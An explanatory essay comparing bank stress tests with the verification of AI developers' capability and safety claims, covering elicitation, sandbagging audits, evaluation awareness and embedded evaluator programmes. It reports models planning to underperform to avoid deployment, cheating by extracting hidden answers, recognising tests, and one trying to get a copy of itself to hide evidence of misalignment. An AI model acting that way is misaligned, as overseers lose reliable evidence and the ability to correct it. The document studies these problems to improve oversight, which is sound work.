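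Several choices had made the test easy to pass. The supervisors marked down government bonds only in the banks' trading books, where banks keep assets they expect to sell soon. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011) noted that the banks held far more of these bonds outside their trading books, and that national supervisors had defined the pass mark inconsistently. If the example bank held 20 in such bonds outside its trading book, a 25% fall in their value would cost it 5 of its 8 in equity, and the test would not have counted that loss. CEBS also counted about €170 billion of government support as capital and did not test whether banks could keep borrowing. According to EUobserver, Olli Rehn, the EU's economics commissioner, later conceded that national authorities had applied the test differently and said that future tests must cover liquidity.

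An outsider could have seen at the time that a pass was weak evidence of a bank's health. If a fifth of the 91 banks, about 18, needed capital, then at least 11 of the 84 that passed would have been weak, because only seven failed. A pass would have raised the chance that a bank was sound only from 80% to at most 87%.

The European Banking Authority, which replaced CEBS, ran a new test in 2011. Dexia, a large Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July and needed a government rescue in October, when it could no longer borrow enough to fund itself. A test of whether a bank has enough capital can miss this kind of failure, because its lenders may withdraw before the losses arrive. The Irish banks passed again, but few investors would have cared, because Ireland's central bank had already run a test in March that went much further, according to The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely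 to be moved*, and had told four banks to raise €24 billion.

Publishing each bank's results did not make the European verdicts credible, but the underlying data were useful. CEBS welcomed the release of detailed figures on each bank's holdings of EU government debt. A sceptical analyst could apply larger losses to those holdings and reach a different verdict.

### How much a supervisor should disclose

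A supervisor that knows which banks are weak may not want to tell everyone. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models banks that each need a minimum amount of cash to avoid a damaging loss. A bank can raise cash by selling its assets, and buyers pay what the assets are worth on average, given what the supervisor has disclosed.

Suppose each bank needs 100 to survive. Half have assets worth 120 and the others have assets worth 90. If the supervisor says nothing, buyers pay every bank the average value, 105, and they all survive. If the supervisor names the weak banks, those banks get only 90, which is less than they need. Silence works as a kind of insurance, because no bank knows in advance whether its assets will turn out to be weak.

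In a crisis, the weak banks' assets might be worth only 60. The average is then 90, so if the supervisor disclosed nothing, outsiders would value every bank's assets below the required 100. Full disclosure would save the strong half. The supervisor can save three-quarters of all banks by giving a high score to all the strong banks and half of the weak ones, because the assets of this group are worth exactly 100 on average. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the supervisor deceives nobody. But an outsider learns less about whether a particular bank is sound from its high score than from full disclosure.

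A test that is too generous achieves nothing, however. If the supervisor gave every weak bank a high score, buyers would again pay 90 and no bank would have enough. The European test of 2010 may have had this problem.

The argument for withholding information is weaker if banks know the quality of their own assets. A bank that knows its assets are worth 120 may refuse to sell at 105, so the supervisor generally has to disclose more to persuade it to take part. Under some conditions, full disclosure is best. *Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) also shows that if the supervisor discloses only in a crisis, disclosure becomes a sign that conditions have deteriorated, which tempts the supervisor to withhold information when it would be most useful.

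Goldstein and Leitner suspect that disclosure in 2009 was mainly meant to convince investors that the government's promise of capital was credible. That fits the share-price evidence and is a reason not to expect the same effect from publishing test results alone.

### What made the values checkable

Because losses and capital are both measured in dollars, the US supervisors could add $82 billion of possible credit-card losses to $99 billion of possible trading losses and compare the total with the capital available to absorb it. They still had to decide how bad a recession to assume, but anyone who disagreed could express the difference in billions of dollars.

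Market prices were of limited help because about three-quarters of the projected US losses were on loans that banks did not report at market value. For those loans, supervisors relied on the banks' records. Investors without access to the records had identified the weak banks but misjudged how much capital they needed.

A supervisor's verdict is also more credible if money depends on it. US banks that fell short had to raise capital, and the Treasury had offered to supply it if nobody else would. But a government that cannot afford to rescue its banks has a reason not to look too hard for losses. Private monitors have conflicts of interest too, since companies pay the auditors that check their accounts and often the agencies that rate their debt.

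The value of a loan becomes clear when it falls due and the borrower repays or defaults. The favourable verdicts on the Irish banks lost credibility within four months, which gave the authorities a reason to change the test and evidence of what was wrong with it. It takes longer to establish the value of assets that a bank values with its own model and need not sell for years. Until then, the bank and its critics can disagree widely about what such an asset is worth, and an auditor may have no better answer than either.

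Developers' claims about AI models are more like those disputed valuations than like quoted prices.

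## Why a model's capabilities are harder to verify

Someone who tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous is more likely to underestimate the model than overestimate it, whereas an auditor who revalues a loan may err in either direction. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or given up too soon. A test therefore shows the minimum a model can do, while claiming that it can't do something is a claim about its maximum.

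When a model fails a capability test, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the capability depends on how well the testers tried to elicit it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a model lacks some capability. If hurried testers would miss the capability in 60% of the models that have it, the model's failure should raise the outsider's confidence only to 87%. If thorough testers would miss it in 10% of those models, the failure should raise that confidence to 98%. One genuine success reduces that confidence to zero in either case.

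Testers need to check that a success is genuine. Anthropic reported in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card that, in one hacking challenge, the model found the answer in a file on the computer instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

Developers try to make failures more informative by using rule-out tests, which set tasks easier than the dangerous one. A model that cannot do the easier tasks presumably cannot do the dangerous one. Anthropic described its AI research tasks this way, and added that a high score would not necessarily mean that the model could greatly speed up research. The reasoning is sound if the tests captured the model's best performance, but it is useful only until models start to pass. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic stopped treating one set of biology questions as a valid rule-out test because it was saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs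 actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk were also saturated. Models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023, but later scored clearly above the experts. A developer whose model passes every rule-out test may still be right that the model is safe, but it has to argue this on other grounds.

### What better elicitation uncovered

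*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, describes three cases in which a different tester or scoring method produced a much higher score. The models are now old, but the gaps indicate how wrong a published score can be.

One example comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the solution it started from, and 1 means it matched a human expert. On some of these tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor. According to the post, METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks, about twice what Anthropic got from the newer model. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. The critic assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse,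 but allowed that there might be a good reason. Either way, someone who read only the system card would have put the newer model at a quarter of expert performance, when it could probably have reached at least half.

In the second case, only the scoring changed. According to the post, Google DeepMind first reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then raised it to about 0.72 by giving the model credit for multiple attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the revised figure as 0.73 and explains that the company recalculated it using METR's method. The card's text still puts the model's average performance at roughly 10–30% of a human expert's, and still uses its poor median performance to argue that it probably couldn't speed up AI research much. Both scores can be correct, because a typical attempt may be poor while the best of several is good.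 But a company using the model for research could keep the best attempt and discard the rest, so the higher score is more relevant to the danger.

The largest gap was on hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta concluded from them that the AI models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated the tests and raised the best score on one group of them from 0.05 to 1.00, a perfect score. Meta had shown each model a program and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason, run code, inspect the program as it ran and correct their mistakes. The table shows their results on this group of tests.

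| | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Meta's prompt | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with tools | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Tools mattered far more than repetition for GPT-4 Turbo but made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so good elicitation does not make every model look dangerous. Wording also mattered. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

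Glazunov and Brand also found an error that inflated scores. Some problems in a second group of tests had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. They still thought that models needed substantial progress before they would meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion was therefore probably right at the time, even though its tests did not support it.

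The critic admits to cherry-picking these examples, because outsiders cannot see enough to study elicitation systematically. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives an idea of how much is missing by comparing developers' reports with STREAM, a list of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of 22 for another. Google's highest score for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19, and Anthropic's highest for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23. Between them, developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one test, so each could report considerably more by copying the others.

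### What 300 failures can rule out

Suppose a tester asks a model to do something dangerous 300 times and it never succeeds. If the model's true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

A success rate just under 1% would still allow almost 10,000 successes in a million attempts. To be 95% confident that the rate would allow no more than ten, a tester would need to see about 300,000 attempts fail in a row.

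The limit also applies only to the elicitation method the tester used. Suppose the model succeeds 0.1% of the time with the tester's prompt and 20% of the time with a better one. The tester has a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts, and would then correctly conclude that the success rate with that prompt is below 1%. But a user who finds the better prompt will succeed, on average, once in five attempts.

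The number of attempts a tester should allow depends on the danger being tested. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Hackers can often tell at once whether an attack has worked, so they can make thirty attempts, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet thirty on most of its hacking challenges. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might need months to discover that the model's instructions were wrong, so the success rate on a single attempt matters more there.

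Bank auditors can usually ignore a problem that affects one case in 10,000. If one of a bank's 10,000 equal-sized loans is worthless, the bank has lost 0.01% of the value of its loans. But one correct answer in 10,000 from a model might be enough for a terrorist who could recognise it.

Averages can also hide rare cases. In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers had 12 hours to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Among Anthropic's own employees, the model raised the average score from 27% to 57%, well below the 80% the company had chosen in advance as a sign of danger. But one participant scored 91%. Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, but a threshold for the average would have missed a lone participant who succeeded.

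### From a test score to a danger

A test score does not measure harm directly, as dollars measure a bank's losses, so someone has to judge how much danger the score represents. In Anthropic's trial, people with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as people without it. The company's analysis suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 in a realistic trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not sure how such results translate into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. A bank also relies on assumptions when it values an asset with its own model, but the result is a price that a buyer might eventually pay.

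Other developers explained less. According to the AI Lab Watch post, OpenAI reported that o3 did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI still judged its models to be only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not explain what result would have changed its mind. It also ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level challenges, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. These judgements may have been correct, but an outsider could not tell what results OpenAI would have considered dangerous.

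A claim that a model lacks a capability also has no set date on which it will be settled, as a loan does when it falls due. A later tester may refute the claim, but no event confirms it, and the developer may withdraw the model before anyone finds a prompt that reveals the capability. Outsiders have no market price to check either, since customers pay only for what a model can do.

### When the model changes after the test

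A model can become more capable after it is assessed and keep the same name, whereas a loan's terms stay the same after an audit, even if its value falls. Google noted in its Gemini 2.5 Pro card that Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on hacking challenges had risen significantly since the company first reported them. It thought the likely causes were further training and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Anyone relying on the original report would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

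Developers allow for this by leaving a margin. Google sets alert thresholds well below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model does not reach an alert threshold, the company assumes versions released before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated only some of the hacking tests, because the March version had reached the alert threshold in that area alone. For the other dangers, it relied on the March results.

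METR reasoned similarly about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, and it judged the new model to be an incremental improvement.

Nobody can repeat every test after every update, so some reasoning of this sort is unavoidable. But the margin has to cover elicitation errors as well as progress. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and a developer sets its alert threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. A model that scores just below the threshold should leave a year before any successor becomes dangerous. If the testers elicited only half of what the model could do, which is roughly the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results on RE-Bench, the developer has only six months.

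Customers also change what has to be verified when they connect a model to their own tools or set several copies to work together. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explained that each step from a model to a larger system to a group of agents adds sources of variation in the results. A developer can test the combinations it sells but cannot anticipate everything customers will build.

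### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a loan, an AI model might behave differently during an audit, even without anything like a human intention to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to avoid ones that replicated quickly. The researchers measured replication only in particular test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others.

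Language models can also reason about tests explicitly. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then considered that this might be a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Answering correctly was the right behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it did not suspect a test.

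By 2026, several people who work on testing had described evaluation awareness as a serious obstacle. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe that nobody is watching. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues that developers overstate how reliable their alignment assessments are. In its view, tests for covert abilities seem weak because models probably recognise them, testers may not have drawn out the models' full abilities, and models could plausibly be sandbagging.

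These are expert judgements rather than measured rates, so an outsider cannot convert them directly into a likelihood ratio. How often a model recognises tests matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a misaligned coding assistant that inserted flaws in 1% of tasks had almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests if it recognised none of them. If it recognised 90% of them and behaved well in those, it could fail only the other 100, and its chance of passing all 1,000 would rise to 37%.

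The same experts still see some value in testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they are not doing so to pursue some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another testing organisation, called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence about safety.

Auditors have trouble noticing when a model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide some of their ability. A second team spent 160 working hours trying to identify those two by reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal computations. It missed one of the sandbagging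 models and accused all three honest ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

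If training can remove sandbagging, a monitor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify it. The monitor would need permission to train the model and at least one correct answer to train it on. Testers can easily supply an answer to an exam question, but they may have none for a task that no human or AI has yet managed. Training on other tasks did not remove sandbagging in this exercise.

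Taylor and colleagues caution against reading their results as detection rates. They used one team of auditors and ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice round in which the auditors did better. They also trained the sandbagging models to behave that way, as a malicious developer might. A model that developed the behaviour by itself could be easier or harder to catch. The exercise still shows that competent auditors can examine a model for weeks and reach a confident but wrong verdict.

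### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

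| How METR scores an attempt that cheats | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out. The highest estimate is at least about 24 times the lowest, whereas the two honest valuers in the earlier example differed by less than 10%.

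Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so how the tester counts cheating determines whether these tasks fall within it. If the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks available, the tester has to extrapolate, and a small change in the scores can greatly change the estimated horizon.

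Each rule is defensible for some purpose. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much proper work the model did, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Scoring cheating as success would mislead a customer who wants working software, but it is more defensible if the worry is hacking, which takes some of the same skills as finding a way round a test. METR also noted that the wording of its prompts and instructions could have affected how often the model cheated.

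METR had its standard rule before it saw these results, so it could not have chosen the rule to get a convenient answer. Even so, it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. An auditor who has no usable price for an asset does much the same, relying on comparable assets and the management's own figures. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it is weaker corroboration than its own measurement would have been, because part of the evidence came from OpenAI.

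### Capability, safeguards and inclination

Despite these difficulties, claims about capability are the easiest to check. A tester can refute a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability by getting the model to demonstrate it, and the better the elicitation, the more informative a failure is. Precision also matters less when a model is far from being dangerous. METR's estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ranged from 75 to 350 minutes. A bank could not survive that much uncertainty about its assets, but even the top of METR's range was less than a working day, and METR could still judge the model low-risk for the dangers it considered. Estimates will need to be more precise as models approach a danger threshold.

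Claims about safeguards are nearly as easy to check. Testers can attack a filter and see whether they get through. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem because a filter that sits outside the model treats testers' requests like anyone else's. But attackers can keep trying after the test ends. Twenty testers working full-time for two weeks put in 1,600 hours, while 10,000 users who each spend an hour trying to break the filter put in about six times as many. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair a safeguard after someone breaks it.

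Claims about a model's inclinations are by far the hardest to verify. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical models that behave identically in every test. One follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. No number of these tests can distinguish the two, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The paper suggests asking developers to pick out the deceptive models in a group by examining only the models' internal workings. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise failed a similar challenge, even with behavioural evidence to help them.

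Good behaviour can become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR added that an ordinary test before release cannot determine whether models have learned to evade detection, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

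Other industries can justify confidence that a failure is very rare without waiting to see how often it happens. Wasil and colleagues note that a nuclear reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers calculate this figure from what they know about how the parts fail and how failures combine. AI developers do not understand their models well enough to make a comparable calculation, so they have to rely much more on evidence from tests of the models' behaviour. That evidence is weakest for inclinations that a model might conceal.

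### Where AI models are easier to check than assets

Outsiders have some advantages in checking AI models that they lack in checking banks. A tester can run exact copies of a model thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a borrower. Repeating a test is often cheap. Glazunov and Brand could correct Meta's results within months because Meta had published its tests and the models were available to them. An investor who doubted a bank's loan losses in 2009 could not recalculate them without the bank's records.

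A demonstration is also more conclusive than a rival valuation. If a critic gets a model to do something its developer said it could not do, the developer can try the critic's method and see whether it works. Someone who thinks a bank has overvalued a building can only offer another estimate until the building is sold.

Many of the difficulties also arise with assets that a firm values using its own model. The table compares these assets with ordinary loans and with an AI model's dangerous capabilities.

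| | Ordinary loan | Asset valued with the owner's model | Dangerous capability of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a check | An estimate that may be too high or too low | The same, with a wider range | Usually a minimum |
| Unit | Money | Money | A score that someone must translate into danger |
| Outside price | Sometimes, from sales of similar loans | None | None |
| When the truth emerges | On repayment or default | On a sale, perhaps years later | When someone succeeds, but nothing confirms a claim of incapability |
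| What changes after the check | The borrower's finances | Markets and assumptions | Tools, training and the version in use |
| Effect of the check on the object | None | None | The model may recognise it and behave differently |
| Importance of rare cases | Usually small | Sometimes large | Sometimes decisive |
| Repeating the check | Requires the bank's records | Requires the records and the valuation model | Often cheap, with the same version and the same test |

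Tests that are cheap to repeat help only the monitors who have access to the model, and before release the developer decides who gets access and for how long. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, according to NPR. Under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

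## What monitors may see and publish

A monitor's chance of detecting a dangerous capability depends on what the developer lets it see. Suppose a tester with full access would find the capability in 90% of the models that have it. If the tester can use only the released version, and its safeguards hide the capability two-thirds of the time, that figure falls to 30%. An outsider who was 80% confident that the model lacked the capability should then be only 85% confident after the tester finds nothing, compared with 98% if the tester had full access. Limited access also makes lying harder to deter. If a developer caught lying loses what it gained and faces a penalty three times as large, the monitor has to check 83% of favourable reports to make lying unprofitable, compared with 28% under full access.

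### What each level of access can test

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface. This suits safeguard claims, because the tester faces the same filters as an attacker. For example, outsiders could attack both Opus 5.5 and the earlier model whose cyber safeguards Anthropic considers comparably robust. A tester may also refute a claim that the model is incapable of something, but a refusal to help is little evidence about whether the model could have. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means the tester knows something about how the system works. That knowledge makes the test more realistic, because attackers who keep trying will also learn about the safeguards.

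To check a claim that a model lacks a capability, testers need the helpful-only version, ideally with permission to train it, since training can undo sandbagging. They could then check whether Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities, without having to get past any filter. The version they test also has to be close to the released model. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) since GPT-4, but if a model improves between the checkpoint and the release, the testers will have measured a weaker model. The helpful-only version is a poor guide to the released model's disposition, because the two differ in the training that shapes responses to harmful requests.

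To assess disposition claims, monitors need to examine the model's internals and how it developed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests halfway through training and in none at the end. A monitor with access to the checkpoints may find that the share of transcripts in which the model mentions being tested rose from 2% to 40% over the same period, and will suspect that the model has learned to behave well when it is being tested. Someone who sees only the final model would miss this rise and find the test results reassuring. Training records can also show whether the developer accidentally rewarded deception, which OpenAI wants assessors to ask about.

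Some favourable claims are about the company itself. Testing a model can't show whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's development, or how hard Anthropic looked before it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. To check such claims, a monitor needs internal records, incident logs and conversations with staff. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report, the company's evidence included test results, an alignment audit, observations of deployed models and descriptions of safeguards. A reviewer can use such material to find conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, but is much less likely to discover results that the company left out.

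Checking marginal-risk claims requires access to more than one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. A monitor with this access can compare rivals' protections even when the rivals cannot. But the participants approved which non-public information METR disclosed, so a company could have kept an unflattering comparison out of the public report.

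### Assurance levels

Readers need a simple way to tell a deep audit from a shallow one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems generally. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

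AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company was deceiving it about something important, so anyone reading an audit today has to allow for that possibility, however good the auditor is.

The paper warns against judging a company by testing one component in isolation, since a model can cause harm without reaching the public. It also notes that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor finds that a monitoring system catches 95% of misbehaviour, that figure should lapse when the company replaces the system or the model it monitors.

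Companies have legitimate secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though these summaries may be unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers', and one of them wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

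### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

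Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can therefore test all four kinds of claim to some extent, and may hear about problems it would not have known to ask about.

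Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These categories are reasonable, but each can exclude evidence that matters for safety. METR cannot see customer data, so it has to rely on Anthropic for evidence about how people misuse the models. If lawyers lead the investigation of an incident, much of the most candid account may be privileged. Architecture details can matter too. A developer may claim that it would notice a model planning something harmful because the model reasons in readable text, but that depends partly on how much reasoning the architecture allows outside that text. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator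 METR employee-level access to its models* describes the redaction ground as covering only "certain" architecture details, which would leave METR with more information than a complete ban would.

Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

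Because Anthropic has named SecureBio and the chapter it is reviewing, outsiders would treat silence about the findings as a bad sign, as in Dye's model. Suppose a reviewer finds the problem in 80% of unsafe models, the developer blocks every unfavourable review, and one favourable review in ten fails to appear for innocent reasons. If no review appears, an outsider should raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 67%. However, naming the reviewer does not stop it from softening its language to win approval.

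Anthropic compares METR's team with the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, since large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The US stress test of 2009 used more than 150 specialists for 19 banks, about eight per bank, so six is not obviously too few for one well-defined exercise. But those specialists shared a method and a unit of measurement, while METR has to design many of its own tests. METR also lacks bank examiners' legal powers to demand information and relies on an agreement with the company it is examining.

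### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro quotes the company as saying that, depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. Each of the four assessors has its own terms, so any one of them may not get everything on this list.

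Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and determined attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
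- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The first three support a claim about disposition, and the last supports a claim about safeguards. In the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. Access to the monitoring systems matters for the third claim because Apollo could not find out what the monitors had missed if it saw only the flagged behaviour.

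METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest to date. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. METR may sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring logs from the run. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. They have also preliminarily agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring, which METR stress-tested in an earlier exercise.

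Goodfire's terms are the least like an auditor's. It will analyse models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should give it little weight as a check on OpenAI's claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing selected alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested,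 what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

The table compares the published terms as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, and selected tests, transcripts and documents |
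| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Information affected by technical, security or intellectual property concerns | Anything beyond the agreed access |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, including those above | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
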